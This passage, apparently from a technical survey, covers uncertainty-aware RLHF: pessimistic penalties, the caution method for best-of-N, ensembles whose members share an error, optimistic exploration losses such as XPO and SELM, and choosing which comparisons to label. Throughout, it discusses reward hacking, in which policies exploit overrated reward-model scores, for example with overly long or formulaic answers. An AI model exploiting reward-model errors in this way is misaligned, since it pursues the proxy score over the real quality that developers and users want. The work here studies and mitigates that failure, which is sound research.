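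The intervals were designed for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws a group of responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of responses with negative ones. In the paper's example, a long, repetitive answer to a request for a brief tip scores 20 and a good short answer scores 8. The long answer raises the group average to 9, so the good answer has an advantage of −0.15 and training makes it less likely.

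To reduce the effect of uncertain scores, they multiply the advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of that response)

The noise variance comes from the width of the interval. The signal variance is the group's variance minus the average noise variance. This factor has the same form as h in the shrinkage formula, and it shrinks both positive and negative advantages towards zero.

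The method therefore differs from pessimism. An uncertain response gains less probability than before if its score is high, but it also loses less if its score is low. In the running example, the variance of the three scores (0.17) is less than their average noise variance (at least 0.29), so the estimated signal is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Training therefore neither exploits B nor suppresses C.

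Pan and colleagues tested how well the intervals identify reliable scores. For each method, the table gives the average squared error of its predictions on the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The first row uses a randomly chosen half.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 0.61 | 1.48 | 0.17 |
| Ensemble | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
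| Calibrated intervals | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

Disagreement within an ensemble is informative about error here, although part of the improvement may come from averaging several predictions. The calibrated intervals do better on all three datasets.

These test responses come from the same source as the training data, where the problem is easiest. The 90% coverage guarantee holds only if the sources match, and policy training breaks this condition by producing new kinds of response. The experiments tested only how well the method predicts ratings, and Pan and colleagues leave a broader evaluation of policy training to future work. Their intervals also cover individual ratings, so they stay wide wherever raters disagree, however much data is collected, which makes them a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty.

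### Caution in best-of-N

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the reward model's internal features to measure how unusual a response is. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce those features on typical responses from the policy. The predictor should make larger errors on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract its squared error, multiplied by a weight λ, from each response's reward score before choosing the best of N. They call this penalty "caution", in contrast to "curiosity", which uses the same kind of error as a bonus to encourage exploration.

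The test used a 3-billion-parameter language model and questions with known answers. The predictor learned only from responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy with N = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

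On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell as the number of responses grew, while accuracy with both the reward model and the penalty kept improving. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, because its scores were so misleading that subtracting a penalty could not fully correct them.

The predictor's training uses no human judgements, so its error measures how typical a response is, not how much people's choices reveal about its value. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. Penalising the predictor's error moved it to 996th, apparently because the answer was not in the required format. A correct answer in the usual format rose from 976th to first. Format is a useful clue on these questions, but the penalty would also favour a wrong answer in the usual format over a correct one in an unusual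 format.

Larger predictors reproduced the features with about half the error of the small ones but led to slightly lower accuracy, because they also reproduced the features of unfamiliar responses. The method therefore relies on the predictor having higher error on unfamiliar responses. Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on ordinary best-of-N, but only in a simplified linear setting with strong assumptions.

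### When every model makes the same mistake

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues give two examples from reward models trained to judge helpfulness. In one, a single model gives a high score to an off-topic response and the others do not, so combining the scores helps. In the other, all the models give a high score to a long reply that fails to answer the user. Because they disagree so little, the reply still scores highly under the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty.

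Policy training exploited and amplified such errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models, but none removed these faults. These experiments used real human judgements, whereas Coste and colleagues' labels came from a gold model and so contained no systematic human error. This may be one reason ensembles looked more successful in the earlier results.

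Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. Suppose each of J models makes an error c + u, where c is common to all the models and u is independent for each. Then

variance of the error in the mean score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = (1 − 1/J) · Var(u)

Disagreement depends only on u, the part of the error specific to each model. As the number of models J grows, a larger share of the error in the mean score comes from c, the part all the models have in common. With five models, Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1 give a disagreement of 0.08 and an error variance of 1.02. With Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, the disagreement is ten times higher, at 0.8, but the error variance is only 0.2. A developer who trusted the ensemble with less disagreement would choose the much less accurate one.

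Adding models helps little when their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, then J models are equivalent to only J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise this number above 2.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the common error can't be detected from the scores alone. If every model adds one point for a confident tone, the scores are the same as they would be if a confident tone really were worth one point. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence of quality. A single outside judge is not enough, because its errors look just like a common error in the ensemble. They show that two outside measures with independent errors would be enough, and suggest an exact checker and a separate judge as one such pair.

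Evidence is mixed on how closely disagreement tracks error. In Pan and colleagues' tests, ensembles identified which scores were more reliable, but the test data resembled the training data. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study in which Gleave and Irving found only a weak relation between a language reward model's estimated uncertainty and its actual error.

### Good responses that look unfamiliar

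Even an accurate measure of uncertainty does not show whether a score is too high or too low. Zhai and colleagues found that their penalty raised the gold score but lowered the reward model's own score. They suggest that the penalty may keep the policy away from unfamiliar responses "whether these outputs are high-quality or low-quality", and they list excessive caution as a limitation. They did not test this explanation separately, but the way the penalty is calculated supports it.

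In the running example, B and C have intervals of the same width, so any penalty weight lowers both scores equally, here by 0.845. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the penalty reduces the share of the overrated B from 49% to 34%, but also that of C, the best response, from 18% to 13%. If people judge only the policy's own responses, C then appears in fewer of the comparisons that would correct its score.

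## Optimism, or rewarding the policy for uncertain responses

A learner that can get new labels may do better by adding the uncertainty allowance to each score instead of subtracting it. This optimistic rule scores each response by its upper confidence bound, the top of its confidence interval, and picks the one with the highest score.

In the running example, the upper bounds are 1.1 for A, 2.7 for B and 1.7 for C, so the learner starts with B. Suppose people compare each response the learner chooses with A a hundred times. B's estimate falls to about 0.3 ± 0.4, so its upper bound drops to 0.7 and C now has the highest. A hundred comparisons of C raise its estimate to about 1.5 ± 0.4. C's upper bound is still the highest, so the learner keeps choosing C, which is the best response, whereas greedy choice and pessimism both end up stuck on A.

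Making this discovery lowers the learner's score at first. A hundred rounds of B earn 80 points less than a hundred rounds of A. C then earns 0.6 points more per round than A, so the learner makes up the loss after about 130 rounds of C.

### Why it can help to try an overrated response

The guarantee mirrors the one for pessimism. Let U(π) be the highest average value that any plausible reward function gives to policy π, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest U. If the true reward function is among the plausible ones, then

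J(π*) ≤ U(π*) ≤ U(π̂), so J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ U(π̂) − J(π̂)

The loss is at most the amount by which the learner overrates the response it picks. This limit is 2.5 when it picks B and 0.1 when it picks C. The loss can therefore be large only when the learner greatly overrates its choice, and labels on that response will shrink the error.

Suppose there are K responses, and the interval for a response with n labels is ± w/√n. An optimistic policy that chooses this response loses at most 2w/√n in that round, and its total loss over T rounds is at most 4w√(KT). The average loss per round is therefore at most 4w√(K/T), which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

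Without new labels, the interval for B never shrinks, and an optimistic learner loses 1.4 in every round. Under pessimism, the limit on the loss depends on uncertainty about the best policy, which a fixed dataset may cover well, whereas under optimism it depends on uncertainty about whatever the learner picks, and the rule favours uncertain picks. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* says that an optimistic choice has two good outcomes, in which either the response is good or the learner gets information that improves its later estimates. The learner gets this information only if the response is labelled.

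### Turning optimism into a training loss

Developers can't easily compute upper bounds for a language model because confidence intervals are extremely difficult to construct for neural networks (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024, *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*). That paper's method, VPO, and two others published the same month, XPO and SELM, build optimism into the training loss instead.

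Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, give the simplest version. Many reward functions may fit the comparisons about equally well, so the learner picks one under which some response would be very good. It minimises

ℓ(r) − α · (highest r(x, y) over all responses y)

where ℓ(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over all comparisons and α sets the strength of the bonus.

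This loss accounts for uncertainty without measuring it. Suppose A's value is known. B has won six of its ten comparisons with A, so with the bonus on B, the loss is lowest when B's predicted chance of beating A is (6 + α)/10, as if α of its losses had been wins. With α = 3, the bonus raises B's estimate from 1.4 to 3.2. After a hundred more comparisons, the same bonus raises it only from 0.3 to 0.4, because the data now outweigh it. The bonus then goes to C, raising its estimate from 0.4 to 1.6, and the learner tries C.

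The strength of the bonus matters, though. With α = 1, C's estimate would rise only to 0.8, and the learner would settle on A, as it would under greedy choice. It tries C only if α is at least about 2.9. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models, where a very small α gave almost the same results as training without a bonus and a large one made the model too optimistic to learn well.

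### From DPO to XPO

For a policy with a KL penalty, the natural bonus is the best value of the penalised objective under r:

J*(r) = max over π of [average r under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] = β log Z

Comparisons don't determine the additive constant in the reward, so adding 100 to every score raises J*(r) by 100 and leaves ℓ(r) unchanged. A learner minimising ℓ(r) − αJ*(r) could therefore increase the bonus without limit and learn nothing. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the reward to average zero over responses from a fixed calibration policy, π_cal.

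This requirement also removes the need for a separate reward model. As in the derivation of the pessimistic method RPO, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, where π is the best KL-penalised policy for r. Averaging both sides over responses from π_cal makes the left-hand side zero. The last term is J*, so

J*(r) = −β · (average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses from π_cal)

The part with π_ref doesn't depend on the policy being trained. Dropping it leaves the loss

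DPO loss + αβ · (average of log π(y|x) over responses from π_cal)

XPO uses the reference policy as π_cal and averages over the reference responses already drawn during training, so it adds only one line to DPO. The extra term lowers the probability of ordinary responses, leaving more probability for unusual ones. The DPO loss counteracts this where people's choices favour the ordinary responses.

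RPO has the same term with the opposite sign. Cen and colleagues add the term for online learning and subtract it for offline learning.

### How the three methods differ

VPO draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy, while XPO draws one from the current policy and one from the reference policy. SELM generates one new response for each prompt, ranks it against two responses already in the dataset, and trains on the best and worst of the three. It also replaces the reference policy after each round.

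XPO has the strongest guarantee of the three. Its bound depends on a number called coverability, C_cov. This is the smallest number for which some single distribution gives every response at least 1/C_cov of the probability that any candidate policy gives it. With two possible responses, C_cov is at most 2, because an even split covers both, however rarely the reference policy gives the better one. After T rounds, the loss of the best policy found is at most of order

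(V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) / T)

apart from a further factor of log T. R is the range of true rewards, V limits the rewards the candidate policies can imply, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and 1 − δ is the confidence level.

The bound has no factor exponential in 1/β, whereas online DPO can't avoid one in the worst case. With β = 0.01, there is a two-response problem on which every policy online DPO produces in the first 134,000 rounds may be suboptimal by at least 1/8. VPO's bound also has a factor exponential in 1/β, so it guarantees little when the KL penalty is weak, which is when deliberate exploration should matter most.

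XPO's guarantee assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss. The bonus makes this policy harder to find, and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* predicts that the difficulty will grow as β shrinks.

Cen and colleagues tested VPO on a bandit problem with ten options and averaged the results of 50 runs. With a suitable α, its regret during the first 100 rounds was slightly higher than that of the version without a bonus, and later it was lower, as in the running example.

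The first language model tests, in 2024, compared XPO and SELM with iterative DPO, the same procedure without the bonus. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained for three rounds on preference labels from other models. The figures are win rates on two chat benchmarks.

| Method and starting model | Benchmark | Iterative DPO | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3% | 29.4% |
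| XPO, Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| SELM, Zephyr | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.2% | 34.7% |

The gains are consistent but small. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* reports that repeating a run with a different random seed can change these win rates by 3 to 4 points, more than any difference in the table. XPO was slightly behind DPO after the first round but overtook it in the second. It also came close to an earlier model that used four times as many generated responses, scoring 2.4 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points higher on Arena-Hard.

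### Removing the exponential dependence on reward range

XPO's bound still contains the factor of e^(2R) that comes from one-sided comparisons, so the number of comparisons it requires grows like e^(4R). *Exploratory Preference Optimization* calls this an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model, but in February 2025 Chen and colleagues proved that a learner can avoid it.

The SE-POPO method uses the policy's predicted chance of beating a fixed opponent as the bonus, instead of the policy's predicted reward. Comparisons measure this chance directly, so the learner can estimate it accurately even when the gap in value is large. The learner then makes its improved policy the new opponent and starts again.

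Suppose the first opponent's response is worth 0 and the best response is worth 10. The best response beats the opponent's 99.995% of the time. A learner that comes within ten percentage points of this win rate must have found a response worth at least 2.2, which becomes the next opponent. After four stages, the opponent is worth at least 8.4. The best response now beats it at most 83% of the time, so comparisons can again distinguish good responses from excellent ones.

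About R stages are enough, and the total number of comparisons grows as R⁷. When R is 10, R⁷ is 10 million, while e^(4R) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The main theorem assumes that the chance of winning is linear in known features, though Chen and colleagues extend it to more general models. The theorem also requires a very small β.

XPO compares new responses with the reference policy's because drawing both from the current policy can stop exploration when β is small. But if the reference policy is weak, its responses soon lose almost every comparison. SE-POPO addresses both problems by comparing new responses with those of a policy that it keeps fixed within each stage and replaces between stages.

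Chen and colleagues tested a version with a simpler bonus, because generating new responses at every training step was too slow. This bonus only lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, much as XPO does. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rates on new prompts of the same kind were 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, they were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%, respectively.

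Both exploratory methods produced slightly longer answers than DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, which lowers the probability of existing responses and so encourages longer ones. Some of the apparent exploration may therefore be extra length, although AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length.

### Do the bonuses really produce optimism?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind these bonuses is faulty. They take J*(r) as the bonus, without a calibration policy, and rewrite the reward in terms of the policy as DPO does. The bonus becomes

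β log(average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from π_ref)

The average is always 1 because the probabilities in π add up to 1. Its logarithm is zero, so the bonus has no effect on the policy.

With some other penalties, the bonus rewards the learner for not exploring. If the penalty is based on the Hellinger distance, the bonus is the average of √(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the reference policy, which is highest when the two policies are identical. For example, with three possible responses and a uniform reference policy, staying at the reference gives a bonus of 1, while moving to probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives 0.88.

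The criticism applies more to the uncalibrated bonus than to the methods people use. Li and colleagues acknowledge that XPO, SELM and VPO work in practice, and the calibration term is the reason they do. They object that VPO's implementation calibrates on rejected responses, whose average reward need not be zero. But the constant in the reward is arbitrary, so we can choose it to make the average zero for any fixed distribution. The more serious problem is that the rejected responses change during training, whereas VPO's proof requires a fixed calibration policy.

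The general exploratory bonus (GEB) uses a function u that decreases as π, the probability the policy gives a response, increases. Under the KL penalty, the bonus is the average of u over responses from the reference policy. u can be, for example, 2 − π or 1/π, and XPO's term corresponds to u = 1 − log π. Similar formulas work for a family of other penalties.

Li and colleagues call a bonus optimistic if it pushes the policy harder towards responses that earlier policies rarely gave. In practice, they use the reference policy's probabilities to decide what is rare. These probabilities are a weak proxy for uncertainty, because a response can be rare under the reference policy even if people have judged it many times. If the reference policy is uniform, as it often is in the running example, this measure doesn't distinguish the well-tested A from B or C.

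The table shows win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts, all with a KL penalty. The last row gives the range over three versions of GEB.

| Method | Mistral | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

None of the three older bonuses clearly beats DPO on both models. GEB does, but by at most 2.6 points, and its responses contain barely more distinct word sequences than DPO's.

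The gains were larger on difficult mathematics. Li and colleagues removed the questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer correctly within two attempts, which left about 12,000. They used a program to check the answers during training, and measured how often the trained models found a correct answer within 16 attempts. On OlympiadBench, the rate rose from 57.8% with DPO to between 64.6% and 65.8% with GEB, and on the 2025 AIME competition from 23.2% to between 28.2% and 29.5%. In theory, exploration helps most in this setting, because good responses exist but the reference policy seldom produces them. The experiment didn't compare GEB with the older bonuses, so it supports exploration in general more than GEB in particular.

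### Explicit bonuses under other penalties

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) returns to explicit upper confidence bounds and proves results for many f-divergence penalties. An f-divergence is the average of f(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π_ref, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the KL penalty, and adding (x − 1)² gives a mixture of KL and χ² penalties similar to the one in χPO.

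Their bonus for a pair of responses depends on how much two plausible reward functions could disagree about it, relative to their disagreement on past comparisons. The regret is at most of order

η · C_f · d · log(NT/δ)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, d is the eluder dimension and C_f depends on the penalty. C_f equals 1 for KL and is below 1 for the mixture. Unlike the guarantees for greedy sampling under strong regularisation, the KL bound has no factor exponential in η. A smaller C_f does not mean better responses, however, because the regret under each penalty is measured against a different objective.

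The bonus requires a difficult optimisation in every round, so Wu and colleagues also propose a method that avoids this optimisation. It samples the responses whose probabilities would change most if their rewards were slightly wrong. For the KL penalty, greedy sampling would give these same responses. The method therefore draws some pairs differently, taking one response from a version of the policy tilted towards high estimates and the other from a version tilted towards low ones.

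In the running example with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the second version gives C a third of the time, compared with 18% under greedy sampling. With β = 0.1, it gives C only about 0.01% of the time, because the tilt doesn't grow as the penalty weakens. The proof that the loss shrinks as 1/T applies only when T is large enough, and a learner with β = 0.1 could wait a long time for its first label on C.

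In simulations with ten possible responses, this second method performed best. Greedy sampling was competitive with the explicit bonus, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the randomness of the greedy policy.

### The costs of exploring

Optimism requires many measurements when most untested responses are bad. In the earlier example, one well-measured response is worth 1, and a hundred worthless ones have each been measured once with an error of standard deviation 1. A worthless response needs about four measurements before its upper bound typically falls below 1. The learner therefore gives worthless responses about 300 more times before it settles on the good one. A language model can produce far more than a hundred kinds of bad response, so the reward model has to generalise from a few of them to the rest.

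The bonuses in XPO and SELM depend on this generalisation too. They lower the probability of familiar responses without specifying which others should become more likely, and DPO already tends to favour responses that nobody has judged. Zhang and colleagues argue that their term counteracts this tendency by steering the policy away from responses with low implied rewards. The term helps only if the implied rewards are informative about unfamiliar text. Thompson sampling follows one plausible reward function drawn at random, so it also needs a realistic set of plausible functions.

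Online training without a bonus is a strong alternative, since it already corrects errors on whatever the policy produces. On ordinary chat prompts, bonuses have added only a point or two on most measures, and changing which model supplies the other response in each pair can matter as much. When Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO without a bonus, drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 91.2% after three rounds, compared with 89.4% when one came from the original model. A bonus is easier to justify on problems like the hard mathematics questions, where ordinary sampling seldom finds a good answer.

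Someone also has to read the bad responses. Paid labellers spend time on them and are exposed to unpleasant text. If the responses go to users instead, some people get worse answers so that later users can get better ones. The language model experiments with XPO, SELM, SE-POPO and GEB did not measure these effects on readers, because other models or programs supplied the labels. Using a model as the labeller also brings back the original problem, because an optimistic policy searches widely for responses that might score highly, and when it finds one that the labelling model overrates, the new label confirms the mistake.

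## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

Optimistic training losses change what the policy writes. A learner can instead keep the policy unchanged, generate several responses to each prompt, and send labellers only the pair whose comparison would improve the reward model most. Generating text costs much less than paying people to judge it, so this can save money even if the learner discards most of the responses.

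To do this, the learner needs a set of plausible reward functions and a rule that uses them to pick a pair.

### Many plausible reward functions

An epistemic neural network, described in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), can supply the reward functions. It has an extra input z, called the epistemic index. With z fixed, it works like an ordinary reward model. A different z gives a different reward function that also fits the labels, so the spread of scores across values of z measures epistemic uncertainty.

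Suppose a set of reward functions predicts, on average, that the first of two responses will win half the time. If every function predicts 50%, they agree that people are evenly split, and another label would reveal little. If half the functions predict 90% and the other half 10%, a single label is strong evidence for one half over the other. An ordinary reward model outputs 50% in both cases. But the chance that the first response wins twice in a row is 25% when the functions agree and 41% when they disagree, so predictions about several labels together can distinguish the two cases.

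The simplest epistemic neural network is an ensemble in which z picks the member. Pessimistic methods penalise disagreement between members, while exploration uses it to choose which responses to test. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a smaller design called the epinet, a small network that takes a large network's features and a random z and adjusts the large network's output. An untrained component makes the reward functions for different values of z differ from the start.

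### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws a reward function at random according to how probable each one is given the data so far, then picks the response that scores highest under it. The chance of picking a response therefore equals the probability that it is the best one.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in two of five. A greedy algorithm would pick the first option and probably never switch. Thompson sampling picks the first 82% of the time and the third 18% of the time. It almost never picks the second, because that option has almost no chance of being the best.

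In the running example, if we treat the intervals as normal distributions, Thompson sampling picks B 69% of the time, A 22% and C 9%. Once labels have brought B's estimate down to its true value, C's share rises to 18%, so the learner keeps testing C.

A comparison needs two responses, so double Thompson sampling draws a second reward function and adds the response that function scores highest. If the two responses are the same, it redraws. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, attributes the method to Wu and Liu, whose version also rules out options that are unlikely to win. The regret of their version grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In the running example, the basic method includes C in about 30% of pairs.

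### Choosing pairs for their information

Thompson sampling only tests responses that might be the best, but sometimes the learner could learn more from another option. Russo and Van Roy's *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) illustrates this with K options, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0. An extra option is never the best, but its reward identifies the best one. With K = 100, Thompson sampling needs about 50 tries on average to find the best option, while a learner that picks the extra option needs only one.

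Their alternative, information-directed sampling, chooses at random from the distribution over options that minimises

(expected regret)² / (information gained about which option is best)

The denominator counts only information about the best option, because other information can be a distraction. In another of their examples, a shop can display any set of products, and the customer always picks their favourite of those on display. The shop knows from the start that displaying everything is best. But if it values all information about the customer's tastes, it may hide the favourite product to find out which comes second.

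*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) gives a theoretical version of the idea for RLHF. Its algorithm maximises expected value plus a term for the information in the feedback, and its regret grows at most in proportion to √T.

Experiments with language models have mostly used a simpler rule, often called infomax. Each plausible reward function predicts the probability that one response beats the other, and the learner picks the pair for which these predictions have the greatest variance. The rule avoids useless pairs of identical responses, because every function predicts 50% for them and the variance is zero.

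| Pair in the running example | Average prediction | Variance of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 59% | 0.022 |
| A beats C | 63% | 0.020 |
| B beats C | 70% | 0.030 |

Infomax pairs the overrated response, B, with the underrated one, C. C's true win rate against B is 80%. If C wins five of six comparisons, its estimate rises from 0.4 to about 1.1, just above A's, while B's falls from 1.4 to about 0.7. The correction is unusually quick because the two errors are equal and opposite, so comparing B with C reveals both.

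### Early experiments with language models

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared several of these rules at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and the rule being tested picked two to compare. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human choice. The learner's reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks that took Gemini Nano's features as input.

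Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which performed best overall. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept collecting information about responses already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling matched the performance that choosing pairs at random reached with 30,000 labels, and needed about a tenth as many.

They also followed one prompt in detail. The simulator chose one response over another 57.5% of the time. A learner without uncertainty estimates ended up ranking the two in the wrong order. The double Thompson sampling learner also underrated the better response at times, but its estimate remained uncertain and later recovered.

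Only the reward model was trained in this work. The language model stayed fixed, and better performance came from selecting the best of 100 of its responses.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, updated the policy as well. Their method, SEA, picks the first response by Thompson sampling. For live users, it picks the second the same way, so that both responses are likely to be good. For paid labellers, it picks the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. In the running example, the rule for labellers pairs B with C 78% of the time, compared with 26% under double Thompson sampling.

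SEA can't search every possible text, so it chooses from a sample of the current policy's responses. It also trains the policy partly on comparisons that members of its ensemble label, without asking people.

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on Reddit summaries, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and another reward model as the labeller. SEA needed a fifth to a half as many labels as online DPO with random pairs. XPO, one of the optimistic methods, gave a small improvement at 1 billion parameters and none at larger sizes. Active preference learning (APL), an earlier rule that selects pairs by the gap in their implied rewards, helped considerably at the smallest size but hardly at all at the largest.

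When Liu and colleagues kept the policy fixed, as in the 2024 DeepMind experiments, performance stopped improving once the reward model had converged. Among the selection rules they compared, choosing pairs purely for uncertainty gave the worst responses during learning but a better final policy than double Thompson sampling. The mixed rule for paid labellers gave the best final policy.

### Online learning with a 9-billion-parameter policy

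The largest reported savings come from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026). The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, and used another 1,000 prompts to choose settings and 1,000 more for the final evaluation.

Training uses batches of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the outcome of each comparison, and the learner requests a label for the pair whose predictions vary most across the ensemble. It updates the reward model, the ensemble and the policy before the next batch.

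Each ensemble member adds the output of a trained network to that of a fixed random network. All the members share the reward model's features, so together they increase the reward model's size by less than 5%.

The selection rule is essentially infomax, although Asghari and colleagues call the method information-directed exploration. Unlike Russo and Van Roy's rule, it doesn't trade off information against regret, and it isn't limited to information about the best response.

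One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", where a human preference label shows which answer people accept.

### The affirmative nudge

In online training of this kind, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Developers could return to an earlier version of the policy or lower the learning rate, but both gave worse results than the remedy Asghari and colleagues found.

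Their policy update takes two responses, Y and Y′, and uses the reward model to predict the probability p that Y would win. It then changes the probability of Y in proportion to

p − ½ + ε

The small positive constant ε is the affirmative nudge. Without it, a response that should win 60% of the time gets a signal of +0.10 and its opponent gets −0.10. If ε = 0.02, the signals become +0.12 and −0.08, so training encourages the better response a little more than it discourages the worse one.

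The learner draws each token from only the five most probable ones, so adding the same constant to every signal tends to raise the probability of those five tokens and lower that of all the others. This may help by stopping the policy from drifting into unusual text. If the responses were ordinary samples from the policy, the constant would have no effect on average.

The update also keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions. This limits sudden changes, but unlike the usual KL penalty, it doesn't tie the policy permanently to its starting point.

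### How much came from new data and how much from selection

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms with similar numbers of parameters and similar update rules.

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Pair that gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random responses |
| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | Current policy, updated after every 64 labels | A random two of 16 |
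| Information-directed | Current policy, updated after every 64 labels | The two of 16 with the greatest variance |

The measure of success was the average probability that the simulated labeller would prefer the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the result the offline algorithm achieved with 200,000.

The online algorithm's advantage over the offline one comes from both labelling the current policy's own responses and the improved updates. The online and information-directed algorithms differ almost only in how they choose the pair of responses to compare. The information-directed algorithm's reward model also has a larger final layer, but a larger layer did not help the other algorithms.

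Both steps produced large gains. Asghari and colleagues plot all four curves but give label counts only for the comparison between the first and last algorithms, so it isn't clear exactly how much of the tenfold saving came from each step. Informative selection accounts for only part of it, because online learning with random pairs already did much better than offline learning. Frequent updates also matter, because at 20,000 labels the periodic algorithm has not yet retrained its policy and is still collecting the same kind of data as the offline algorithm.

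The four algorithms do not include double Thompson sampling, which beat infomax in 2024. Infomax may work better when the policy is also learning, because once the policy stops producing poor responses, they no longer appear in the comparisons. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly at the larger scale.

### The projected thousandfold gain

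Asghari and colleagues also predict that their algorithm with a million labels would match offline training with a billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. The experiments stopped at 200,000 prompts, with one label each. The projection therefore extends the information-directed curve to five times the available data and the offline curve to 5,000 times.

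The result is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. The gain grows from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed algorithm as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

The formula also assumes that every win rate eventually approaches 100%. In the 2024 experiments, all the curves seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. If the offline curve levels off, offline learning may never match the new algorithm, however many labels it uses. If the information-directed curve levels off first, the gain could be much smaller than predicted.

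Even the measured gain comes from simulated feedback. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices supplied all the labels and also scored the results, so any response it overrates counts as good, as in the earlier experiments with gold models. The simulated choices also follow the Bradley-Terry model, as the learner assumes, whereas people's choices may not. The experiment shows that the algorithm learns this simulator's preferences with far fewer labels, but the saving with human labellers could be different.

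### When random pairs do as well

Two other studies from 2026 found that selecting pairs for uncertainty or likely quality gave little or no benefit. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested APL in online DPO with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. APL's win rates were no better overall than those of random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. APL did make training more stable for one fragile model, Gemma-2B. In one setting, that model's average score on standard ability tests fell by 12 points with random pairs (with large differences between runs) but by only 0.4 points with APL.

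APL selects prompts on which the policy's responses vary widely, then chooses pairs of those responses with a large gap in implied reward. It does not measure disagreement between plausible reward functions, so its failure is weak evidence against Asghari and colleagues' method.

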